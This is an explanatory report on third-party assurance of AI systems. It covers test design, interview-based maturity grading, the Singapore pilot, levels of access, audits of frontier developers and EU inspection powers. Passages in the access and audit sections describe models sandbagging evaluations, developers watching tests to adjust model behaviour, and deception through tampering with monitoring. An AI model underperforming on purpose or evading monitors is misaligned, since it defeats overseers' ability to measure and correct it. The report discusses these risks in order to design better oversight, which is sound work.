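When a firm orders an assessment to satisfy a customer, an insurer or a law, it and its assurer have to agree on what to assess and how. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that relies heavily on interviews and documents and covers a system from the first idea to daily use. Resaro starts with automated tests of the finished system. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore tried outside testing on a larger group of real products, 17 applications in all.

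### Fixing the claim and the criteria

An assessment needs a claim specific enough to turn out false. For the CV tool, the claim could be "When version 3 of the tool shortlists applicants for British warehouse jobs, disabled applicants pass at no less than 90% of the rate for equally qualified applicants without a disability." This specifies the version, the use, the people affected and the result that would count as failure. The parties should also agree on who will rely on the result. An employer that hires accountants would learn little from a test on warehouse jobs, so the supplier needs to know which customers it wants to convince before it pays for a test.

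Firms in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot found it hard to decide what to test. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched the pilot in February 2025 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. They matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). The applications included an airport chatbot, a tool that summarises medical reports and an anti-money-laundering assistant. The testers had to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it.

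Deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, breaches of rules that applied to their particular use, and harmful content. Published lists of AI risks are long, and few firms had automated this kind of work before, so there was little precedent for what a good output looked like. The bank Standard Chartered and its tester, PwC, started with a full list and rated how much each risk mattered. Changi Airport and its testers started with what mattered to the airport and the people using its chatbot. The foundation found that the second approach was often quicker, but warns that firms may have to justify their choices afterwards. The supplier of a CV tool should probably start with the list if it expects questions from a regulator.

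One application in the pilot, from the company MIND Interview, screens job candidates. Its tester, Fairly, measured impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. An impact ratio is one group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

A ratio like this wouldn't settle the claim about warehouse jobs, because the groups may differ in qualifications. The tester could also submit the same CV twice, mentioning a disability only the second time, and compare the results. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that grew out of the pilot, includes both methods.

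Even a standard measure needs a definition. The foundation's example is "faithfulness", which can mean that the source supports a statement or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If the CV tool's summary says an applicant speaks French but the CV doesn't mention languages, the summary fails on the first definition and passes on the second.

### Interviews and documents

Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, want assurers to examine both how a team built a system and what resulted. The assurer first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. For the CV tool, these would range from the supplier's executives to recruiters and applicants. The assurer then uses a responsibility matrix to record how involved each role was at each stage, from deciding whether the system was worth building to monitoring it in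 use. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because responsibilities differ between projects.

The matrix helps the assurer decide what to ask each person. The assurer asks everyone some general questions, such as what they were responsible for and what they would change. Leaders may also have to say which alternatives to AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down. Developers explain how the model performs for different groups, and end users say whether they had any part in designing it. The assurer also collects data, code, models and documents to check what people say in interviews.

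The assurer uses this evidence to fill in a maturity matrix. The report template lists 41 topics, each with one grade for the process and another for the outcome, so a full assessment has 82 grades. Each grade is Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. For example, a team's process for responding to harm is Lagging if the team has never considered what to do when the model hurts someone. An Industry-Leading outcome requires real-time monitoring, a tested way to return to an earlier version, and records of incidents.

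The lowest grade in each stage determines that stage's rating:

| Lowest grade in the stage | Rating for the stage |
|---|---|
| No grade possible, because the assurer lacked access | 1: inadequate access |
| Lagging | 2: below baseline expectations |
| Basic | 3: meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice |
| Intermediate or Industry-Leading | 4: meets best practice |

The lowest stage rating becomes the rating for the whole system. This stops good results in one area from hiding bad ones in another, but it is very strict. If a supplier has a 99% chance of reaching at least Intermediate on each of the 82 grades, and the grades are independent, it has only a 44% chance of getting the top rating (0.99^82 ≈ 0.44).

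The overall rating also combines problems of very different importance. A supplier that kept no records of how it chose its model gets a 2, and so does one that never considered how to respond to harm. A supplier heading for a 2 could withhold a document and get "inadequate access" instead, which may sound less damaging. The report template includes all the individual grades, which an employer should read before relying on the overall rating.

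### What two trial runs found

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems, with interviews of one to two hours each. The first system tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The researchers interviewed four people who had worked on it. The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. For that system, they interviewed seven people, including three end users.

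The document tool seems to have been a mistake from the start. One interviewee said the business started the project because it was eager to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The team had not properly consulted the intended users, and a designer said it was "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end user wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had left gaps in what people knew about both projects.

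These findings are useful, but they don't show how accurately either system worked. The researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documentation that the outcome grades require. Under their own rules, both systems would presumably have received a 1 for inadequate access. The trials tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the full method. The researchers also ran both trials themselves and revised their materials after the first, so it is unclear how well another assurer could use the method.

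They then interviewed six experts: three from large financial companies, two lawyers at a large car company and a director of a non-profit. Most thought the framework covered the right stages and people, and expected experienced assurers to learn it easily. Some worried that two assurers would grade the same system differently, and one repeatedly called the framework too high-level. But the experts were reacting to a short presentation of the method, while one of the housing tool's users had answered the real questions. That user struggled with them and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

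The experts were much less confident that firms would volunteer. One of the lawyers could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance, since internal teams often know the business and the system better. Three experts suggested that industry-specific versions might make firms more willing. Kim and colleagues conclude that the necessary incentives don't currently exist. That conclusion is unfavourable to the market of PwC, which sells assurance and sponsored the university centre that funded part of the work.

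They propose assessing systems early, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still around. This might have saved the firm the cost of the document tool. But executives who want to be seen doing something with AI are unlikely to pay an outsider to question the idea. An early assessment also can't measure a CV tool's bias before the tool is built. Kim and colleagues suggest studying whether regularly publishing assurance reports would put pressure on firms through their reputations and customers.

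### Testing the system

Resaro's method, the AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI), begins by defining what "good" means for a particular use. The assurer typically chooses about fifteen indicators and writes them in language that managers can understand. Each indicator has automated tests and a grade from A to E. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Resaro doesn't combine the grades, because a single score would hide differences that buyers need to see.

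Resaro applied the method to a legal research service that uses retrieval-augmented generation. When a lawyer types a question, the system retrieves relevant cases and legislation, and a language model writes an answer from them. Resaro tested whether answers were correct and complete, whether the system would reveal confidential information such as its hidden instructions, and whether its answers stayed consistent when the same question had typos or different wording.

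Resaro measured accuracy in two ways. Correctness was the share of claims in a reference answer that also appeared in the system's answer. Faithfulness was the share of the system's claims that the retrieved sources supported. In an invented example, the reference answer makes five points, but the system retrieves a minor case and misses the leading one. The minor case supports all four claims in the system's answer, so faithfulness is 100%. Only two of those claims match points in the reference answer, so correctness is 40%.

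- Faithfulness: 4 ÷ 4 = 100%
- Correctness: 2 ÷ 5 = 40%

A lawyer would receive a well-sourced answer that left out most of the relevant law. Resaro found a similar problem in the real system. Faithfulness was high, but the system often failed to retrieve the most relevant documents from its database. The engineers therefore knew to improve the search function rather than try to stop the model inventing things.

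That is a good argument for testing parts of a system separately, but Resaro doesn't publish the scores, so readers can't tell how poor the retrieval was or whether it improved. Resaro also sells these tests and the platform that runs them, and it chose which cases to present. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes a test of what appears to be the same system, the Singapore Academy of Law's LawNet AI.

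Changi General Hospital's test in the Singapore pilot also covered the internal steps of its application, which summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. The tester, Softserve, first compared the final output with an expert's answer. It then checked separately whether the application had extracted the right facts, and whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the standard medical guideline. These two checks used ordinary code, so the result depended less on an AI model's assessment.

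Many of the pilot's tests did depend on such opinions. Thirteen or fourteen of the 17 used a language model to score the application's answers (the foundation's text and table give different figures), and about as many used human reviewers. A model can score thousands of answers cheaply, but it can make the same mistake in all of them, so most testers compared a sample of its scores with human judgements.

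### Deciding what is good enough

The parties should agree on a pass mark before they see the results, since a supplier with a disappointing score has an incentive to argue for a lower pass mark. IMDA includes thresholds in the first step of its procedure but gives no universal pass mark, because a medical tool needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer questions.

Changing a threshold often reduces one type of error but increases another. In another of Resaro's cases, a healthcare provider wanted AI to pick out abnormal chest X-rays for urgent review. A more sensitive setting misses fewer abnormal X-rays but sends more healthy patients to the front of the queue. Resaro compared the system with a practising radiologist and looked for the setting that best suited the clinic. Testing could not determine how many false alarms to accept for one fewer missed case, which is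 a medical judgement.

The number of test cases limits what an assurer can conclude. Most testers in Singapore used a few hundred. If a system passes all 300 randomly chosen cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That may be fine for a tool that summarises meetings, but a CV tool that handles 200,000 applications a year could mishandle 2,000 of them at that rate.

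Rare failures need far more tests. In an article in the pilot report, Guardrails AI, a testing firm, says that about 10,000 prompts would catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. This is a mistake. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 independent tests is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%

Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 tests. The correct number strengthens Guardrails AI's broader point that blind testing is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Testers can improve their chances by deliberately looking for failures, but the resulting failure rate doesn't reflect ordinary use.

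### Reporting the limits

Kim and colleagues' template requires the assurer to state the date of the review, whom it interviewed and which documents it saw. The template's recommendations for topics graded Lagging or Basic come from the next level of the maturity matrix, so the firm knows what would earn a better grade.

Different readers also need different amounts of detail. When Resaro tested a chatbot that answers questions about crime statistics in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, the interior minister received grades on 12 indicators to help decide whether to launch it. Ministry staff could examine individual prompts to see where the chatbot failed and whether those failures mattered.

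A report should also state what the assurer left out. In 2026 the testing firm AIDX checked a feature on the recruitment site JobStreet that tells job seekers how well they fit a vacancy. The bias tests covered race, gender, language, education and previous employers, but not age or disability. An employer told only that the tool had passed "a bias test" could easily assume that the test covered disability. For the CV tool, leaving out disability would be the most important omission.

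Sometimes the public never learns the result of an assessment. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation did not ask to see any scores from the pilot. Their *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) explains that participants in the permanent programme that followed publish how they tested an application but keep the results confidential. This probably makes firms more willing to take part, but it also lets a firm truthfully advertise its participation even if its application did badly.

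### What an assessment costs

For many of the pilot's assessments, the deployer and tester together worked 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. A few took hundreds of hours. These figures are probably low for a commercial assessment, because the firms spent much of the short pilot deciding what to test and had little time left to run the tests.

AIDX's work on JobStreet took longer. AIDX spent 40 working days on it, and JobStreet's owner, SEEK, spent another four, for a total of 352 hours at eight hours a day.

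| AIDX's work | Days |
|---|---|
| Understanding the application and its inputs | 10 |
| Choosing industries to cover | 2 |
| Creating fictional candidates | 3 |
| Building the test datasets | 15 |
| Analysing results and drafting the report | 10 |

Prices are harder to find than working hours. The pilot report gives no fees, and the sandbox's terms suggest some testers worked unpaid, perhaps hoping to win paying clients later. At an assumed rate of £1,000 a day, AIDX's 40 days would cost £40,000, close to the £50,000 audit in the earlier examples. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation planned to pay part of deployers' testing fees, which suggests they saw cost as an obstacle.

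### Why bespoke tests do not scale

Three quarters of AIDX's time went on work before it analysed any results. Testing a second recruitment tool would still take 22 days, a saving of 18, even if AIDX could reuse all its fictional candidates and datasets. Large companies can afford such testing more easily than small ones. Resaro warns of a two-tier system in which the firms least able to cope with an AI failure are also the least able to test for one. Buyers also can't easily compare results across tools, because each tool has had a different test.

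Public benchmarks are cheaper and easier to compare, but a good score may not mean a system performs well in real use. Resaro gives the example of medical transcription software that does well on clear studio recordings but has to deal with accents, background noise and people interrupting one another in a clinic. Developers can also tune a product to a well-known benchmark without making it better at the job. Only five of the pilot's 17 tests used benchmarks, mainly for general risks such as harmful content.

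Resaro's approach is to build automated tests around standard tasks so that assurers can reuse them across products, which should make repeat tests much cheaper. But some of the cost will remain. In its work on LawNet AI, Resaro found that general-purpose test data misses errors a legal expert would notice, and that a small change in a question can change the correct answer, so someone who knows the law still has to check the questions and answers. Finding or creating test data was also the most common difficulty in the Singapore pilot, where 13 of the 17 participants struggled with it.

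IMDA has tried to share some of this work through a starter kit, which recommends public benchmarks for several common situations, such as harmful content, and explains how to design a test when none fits. The kit recommends no benchmark for bias in decisions, because each use has its own definition of fairness. The supplier of a CV-screening tool would still need a custom test for bias, its most important risk.

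Singapore is also trying to turn its methods into international rules. It has proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. Shared methods would make results easier to compare, even if the tests remain expensive.

The number of tests has grown modestly. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) says that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, and describes 13 new cases. The total probably includes the 17 from the pilot. If so, the programme completed only 13 further tests in about a year, despite government support, free introductions to testers and confidential results.

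### After deployment

A test result applies to the version the assurer examined. Kim and colleagues recommend assessing a project after each stage if resources allow, and checking each time whether the team has acted on the last recommendations. When a change to the CV tool calls for a new test, the supplier can save money by rerunning the original test cases, along with some new ones to check that its engineers haven't fixed only the old failures.

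Retesting won't catch problems that appear when the software stays the same but the applicants or recruiters change. Catching them requires monitoring. Assurers told Partnership on AI that clients request monitoring less than any other service, and that most assurance takes place before deployment.

The reason may be partly commercial. A report before launch can help a supplier win a contract, while monitoring is a continuing expense that may reveal a fault the supplier has to fix. There are practical obstacles too. AI Verify Foundation notes that some applications don't keep detailed enough records of their answers, and that firms may need to remove personal information before they can use those records for testing. The pilot could not use live data.

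An employer could begin by recording how often recruiters overrule the CV tool and, if applicants agree to say which group they belong to, how many from each group pass. Small numbers would make the results hard to interpret. If 20 disabled applicants apply each month and 30% normally pass, the employer would expect six passes, but would see three or fewer in roughly one month in nine even if nothing had changed. An assurer that combined several months of results from several employers would notice a real decline much sooner. Earlier detection is a stronger reason to buy outside monitoring than a general promise of continuous oversight.

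AI agents make monitoring more urgent because they can take actions as well as give answers. Partnership on AI warns that an agent's mistakes in planning or using other software may go unnoticed, and argues for detecting failures as they happen. A monthly review could show that a recruitment agent had rejected the wrong applicants, but the agent might already have emailed them.

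## Getting access to the system and its records

To find out why an AI recruitment agent rejected the wrong applicants, an assurer needs the agent's instructions, a record of its actions and a list of recent changes to the software. Other people hold all of these, and what they agree to share limits what the assurer can conclude.

### What to ask for

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government lists the information that assurers need. For the CV tool, this would include:

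- requirements that state what the tool is for and where its use should stop
- the data the supplier trained it on, the CVs that go in and the scores that come out
- the algorithm and the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it learned in training
- records of monitoring, updates and repairs since launch
- documents that show who manages the tool and who approves changes

Few assessments need everything on the list, so it makes sense to choose what to request based on the claim being tested. To test whether disabled applicants pass at 90% of the rate for equally qualified non-disabled applicants, an assurer needs the tool and enough suitable CVs. If the supplier also claims that it never trained the tool on health records, the assurer needs the training data, because no number of test CVs could prove that claim.

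### What each level of access can show

Testers have black-box access if they can only submit inputs and see outputs, and white-box access if they can also inspect the model's weights and workings. Grey-box access is in between. The table adds one level below black-box access and one above white-box access.

| Access | What the assurer sees | What it can conclude | What it can't conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
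| Documents only | Policies, change records and the supplier's own test reports | The supplier has a testing process and reports a pass | The tool works, or staff follow the process |
| Black-box | The tool's answers to CVs the assurer submits | The tool treated matching CVs differently in this test | Why it did so, or how it treats kinds of CV nobody tried |
| Grey-box | Also logs, hidden instructions or the model's probability for each answer | Which step produced the gap, and whether the tested settings match those in use | What in the training caused it |
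| White-box | Also weights, code and training data | Likely causes inside the model, and abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out | Whether the supplier runs other, riskier versions |
| Full inspection | Also staff, decision records and every other system | Whether the company does what its policies promise | That nobody has hidden anything |

Grey-box access can save a lot of testing. Suppose the model in the CV tool answers "shortlist" or "reject", and that mentioning a disability lowers one applicant's chance of "shortlist" from 70% to 66%. An assurer who sees only the answers has to run each version of the CV about 2,100 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, at the usual 5% significance level:

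(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.66 × 0.34) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 2,100

An assurer who can read the model's probabilities can get both figures by running each version of the CV once. This works if the model answers immediately, but not if it first writes out reasoning that varies from run to run. In either case, the assurer needs to test many different CVs to learn whether the gap between the figures is general.

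Sources define "black-box" and "grey-box" access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count a model's probabilities as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include them in a level they call black-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" describes a firm that holds logs and prompts but can't see inside the model. The phrase "grey-box access" in a contract could therefore mean several things, so it is safer to list the items covered.

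Black-box tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A model that gives an assurer working instructions for an attack is capable of doing so, but if it gives none, it may be incapable, the questions may have been poor, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2025 METR tested OpenAI's o3 model and warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) argues that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

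Assurers also need enough time to test a model. Charnock and colleagues treat testing time, access to the model and information about it as separate things, because a developer can provide plenty of one and little of the others. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An assurer with full access to a model for five days may well learn less than one with black-box access for two months, which has time to design its own tests, find the mistakes in them and run them again.

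### Why firms refuse

Many firms worry about trade secrets, and even partial access can reveal some. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can use a model's probabilities to work out its size and design. An assurer with several developers as clients could also accidentally pass know-how from one to another. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies becoming more secretive as they compete, although some developers, such as DeepSeek, publish at least part of what an outsider would need.

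Security is a stronger objection to giving access to frontier models than to ordinary business software. Evaluators want a version without safeguards to learn the worst the model can do, and that version would be just as useful to a criminal. Privacy is the bigger problem with the CV tool, because its logs contain real people's work histories, some of which mention illness. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law limits access to some datasets, and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

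Assurers and officials had already reported problems with launch deadlines and poor record-keeping, which have little to do with secrecy. Even a willing supplier can't provide a change history it never kept. According to the UK government, firms that don't know what an assurer needs may also fear sharing too much. That fear is reasonable because unnecessary disclosure creates security and privacy risks without improving the assessment.

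An assurer can sometimes tell these reasons apart by offering a safer arrangement, such as reading the records in the supplier's office. A supplier worried about leaks should be willing to accept. If it refuses, the records may not exist, or they may show something it doesn't want to disclose.

### When the model belongs to someone else

An employer that wants an assurer to inspect everything may be unable to arrange it. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a firm that deploys another company's model typically holds logs, prompts, stores of reference documents and traces of what agents did, but no weights or training data. The supplier of the CV tool is in this position. The employer is further removed and may have only its applicants' CVs and the scores the tool returned.

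Neither has much power over the model's developer. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, points out that these firms depend on the developer for their business. They can complain to the EU's AI Office, but the developer might retaliate by worsening its service, raising prices or cancelling the contract. Uuk wanted the EU to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The final rules protect confidential information in general, but don't mention complainants' identities.

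An assurer can check some claims about a downstream company's product without examining the model underneath, such as whether the CV tool marks down disabled applicants. For these claims, Brundage and colleagues go too far in arguing that an audit of the company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. But an assurer who hasn't examined the model may be unable to tell whether a fault lies in the supplier's instructions or the developer's model, and can't promise that the result will hold after the developer's next update. The supplier can reduce the second problem by using a fixed version of the model, if the developer offers one, and retesting before it moves to another.

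### Contracts, guidelines and secure facilities

The best time for an employer to ask for access is before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The contract can require the supplier to keep logs, allow an outside assessment, give notice of changes and seek similar promises from the model's developer. Large customers will find this easier than small ones.

Brundage and colleagues want agreements with auditors to state what auditors may examine, how they may store and use that material, and who will resolve disputes quickly. The developer should also promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's test questions without permission, since a model trained on them may pass the next test without being any safer. If a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion. That would close a loophole in Kim and colleagues'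 grading scheme, in which a supplier could withhold a document to receive "inadequate access" instead of a bad grade.

Other industries have cheap ways to protect secrets. Charnock and colleagues list confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, reading rooms on company premises and logs of who opened which file. They also suggest limiting each person to the information their task requires. These measures are probably enough for most business AI. The CV tool's supplier, for example, could remove the names and contact details from its logs and let the assurer read them on a company laptop.

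A secure enclave may help when the developer and the evaluator both want to keep their material secret. This is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads its questions, and neither sees the other's material, only the results they agreed to release. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic piloted the idea with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenMined's PySyft software has run such tests on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time, and that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently. An enclave also doesn't help an assurer interview staff or recover information that nobody recorded.

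Standards and guidelines are less ambitious than enclaves but could help more firms. As an example of a transparency standard, the UK government cites IEEE 7001, from the engineers' professional body, and describes it as a requirement for all government-funded AI systems. That seems too strong, because a standard binds only those who adopt it or are required to follow it by law or contract. The government also wants guidelines on sharing information, based on the assurance consortium's map of what assurers need. Unlike an enclave, guidelines based on a good map would show a supplier which records to keep and which requests go too far.

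### Auditing a whole frontier developer

Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed proposal for access to frontier developers in January 2026. They want auditors to check both whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting important files
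- theft of or tampering with models and data
- harm that develops as people use AI, such as emotional dependence

Unfair hiring is not among their examples, so an employer might learn little about bias in the CV tool even from a thorough audit of the model's developer.

The auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. A developer might pass an audit of its public chatbot while its staff use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. It might protect its public service but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Two components that are safe separately can also become dangerous together, for example when an agent breaks a harmful task into harmless-looking steps.

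Auditors would look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. Computing records show how much work a company's chips have done. If the declared training runs account for only part of that work, the company may have a model it hasn't disclosed.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

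| Level | Length | Main access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, computing records, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
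| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, any decision and all relevant staff | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor should word its conclusions to fit the assurance level. After an AAL-1 audit, it might report that it found no evidence in three weeks that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it could say that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure for that model. It would need AAL-3 to say that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI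 and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies.

In December 2025, practice was well below this. Few evaluators had more access than the public, and those who did usually examined a model once, before release, and paid little attention to the company that developed it. Some developers' reports didn't name the evaluators. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage analysis was one of the most thorough outside reviews at the time, yet Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level.

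### Are deeper audits worth the cost and the risk?

A $1 million fee is small for a company that spends billions on computing, but skilled staff are harder to spare. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may have few people who can set up secure access, and that those people may be busy. They suggest using standard terms and having one staff member coordinate each evaluation, which would shorten negotiations but leave most of the engineering work. They also argue that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the burden, since companies already volunteer for outside evaluations. But those evaluations have mostly been shallow, so they are weak evidence that companies would find deeper ones worthwhile.

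Brundage and colleagues hope that automation will make audits cheaper, but concede that more capable models may need more testing, which would cancel out the saving. They also worry that responsible developers will pay for audits while careless ones avoid the expense, which is one argument for making audits compulsory. Several of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and these organisations would probably gain work if developers followed the paper's advice.

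The security objection is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues compare it to a problem in arms control, where the facts that would prove a country is keeping a treaty are often the ones it most needs to hide. They suggest vetting auditors strictly and dividing the secrets among them, so no single leak reveals everything. But they also want auditors to judge the company as a whole, which is difficult if each auditor sees only part of the information. Someone has to combine what the auditors find, and that person becomes the most valuable target for a spy.

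Their other suggestions include using AI to summarise documents too sensitive to share. The auditor would have to trust the summary, and a company's own model would be a poor choice to write it. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about a model without revealing anything else. They would avoid that problem but aren't yet efficient enough to use at scale. The first two levels can rely mostly on ordinary confidentiality measures, so the security objection is stronger against AAL-3 and AAL-4 than against what the paper recommends now.

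### The European Commission's power to demand access

A developer can turn away a private auditor, but it risks a fine if it refuses the European Commission. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, or to judge whether the developer complies with the law when the information the office has gathered isn't enough. The office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

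The European Commission proposed the detailed rules on access in March and adopted them on 20 July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). They came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, as Uuk explains, the developer could watch the tests and adjust the model's behaviour. Outside experts who work for the Commission must keep what they see confidential and maintain suitable security.

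Uuk had also asked for explicit access to versions without safeguards, enough time for complex evaluations and published summaries of the findings. The final rules don't mention versions without safeguards, although access equal to an employee's could include them. They also don't set a minimum length for evaluations or require the Commission to publish its findings. The AI Office could therefore find a serious weakness in the model that the CV tool runs on without the supplier or the employer hearing about it.

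These powers also don't extend to a private assurer hired by a supplier, and they cover general-purpose models rather than the products other firms build on them. A July 2026 change to the AI Act gave the Commission sole supervision of some finished systems, with new powers of inspection. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes two groups: systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A CV tool that a small supplier built on another company's model would normally be in neither group. Draft rules for these investigations were open for comment until 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. They cover who may see the evidence and how long the Commission has to impose a fine, and don't expand what inspectors can examine.

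The AI Office is also considering longer assessments by outsiders. On 27 November it published the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators work with a developer's internal models, staff and documents for an extended period, much as employees do. The call asks whether evaluators should see training data and incident records, how long they should stay, who should settle disputes over scope, and when a developer may delay or redact a report. The arrangement resembles AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if companies and governments invested quickly, but that date looks optimistic with such basic questions still open a month before.

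## Checking that an assurer is competent

An assurer can have every log and document it asks for and still test an AI system badly. The client often can't tell, because it hired the assurer for skills it lacks. The voluntary commitment that leading AI developers signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who qualifies. Desai runs Schellman, an accredited assurance firm that would probably gain from stricter entry rules, but without a definition, two developers could indeed keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

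### People, processes or firms

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to vouch for assurers. For a bias audit of the CV tool, for example, a scheme could check the auditor, the auditor's method or the auditor's firm. The government left out certification of AI products.

| | People | Processes | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Auditors earn a certificate or join a register | A certifier confirms that a method, such as a bias test, follows a standard | UKAS confirms that a firm is competent, impartial and consistent |
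| Precedent | UK Cyber Security Council | Common Criteria, for IT security | UKAS accreditation of certifiers and laboratories |
| Cost | Course fees, which assurers find high | Six months to a year per Common Criteria certificate, at prices that deterred many firms | No official estimate |
| Readiness in 2025 | Some certificates, but no agreed list of skills | Some standards, but very few certificates | Limited schemes, including a pilot for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers |
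| What it could fix too early | The skills an auditor needs | The way to run a test | The requirements for a whole firm |

A certificate shows that someone has learned a subject, while registration means that an industry authority has judged their skills and experience against a professional standard, as in teaching or dentistry. The UK Cyber Security Council has one standard of competence for its whole field, with specialisms within it. AI assurance would probably need specialisms too. The government's research with the Alan Turing Institute found that people who audit governance rely more on leadership and strategy, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge.

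A personal credential can't show whether the auditor's firm will allow enough time for the job. A process certificate relates more directly to how the work is done. BSI already bases its algorithm testing service on technical standards, including ISO/IEC 24027 for measuring bias. An employer could use a certificate against that standard as evidence that an assurer measures bias in a consistent, repeatable way.

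Assurers often combine several processes in one bespoke job, and each process might need its own certificate. Certification could also lag behind good practice. If a certificate took nine months to get and good practice changed once a year, assurers would spend nine months of every year having to choose between an old certified method and a better uncertified one. The government also warns that certifying a method may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

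Accountants already have a general standard for assurance, ISAE 3000. Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, says that assurers can apply it to AI but that it may not be enough (*Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, ICAEW, 2025). The standard covers planning, evidence and reporting, but it doesn't give a method for measuring how a CV-screening tool treats disabled applicants.

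Accreditation covers the whole firm. The government thought the market was too new, and its services too varied, for one general set of requirements. It suggested starting more narrowly, by having an accredited certifier check how an assurance firm manages its work. A firm with careful record-keeping and a good complaints procedure might do well in such a check even if its bias tests were weak.

### Why the government started with people

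The government put professionalisation first largely because the alternatives, process certificates and accreditation, both depend on technical standards, and few suitable ones exist for AI. It is probably easier to agree on what an auditor should know than on how to run every test, and a registered auditor can adopt a better test as soon as one appears. The government also expected credentials to help assurance firms win clients and to give newcomers a reason to train. It proposed starting with AI auditing, which is more mature than the rest of the field.

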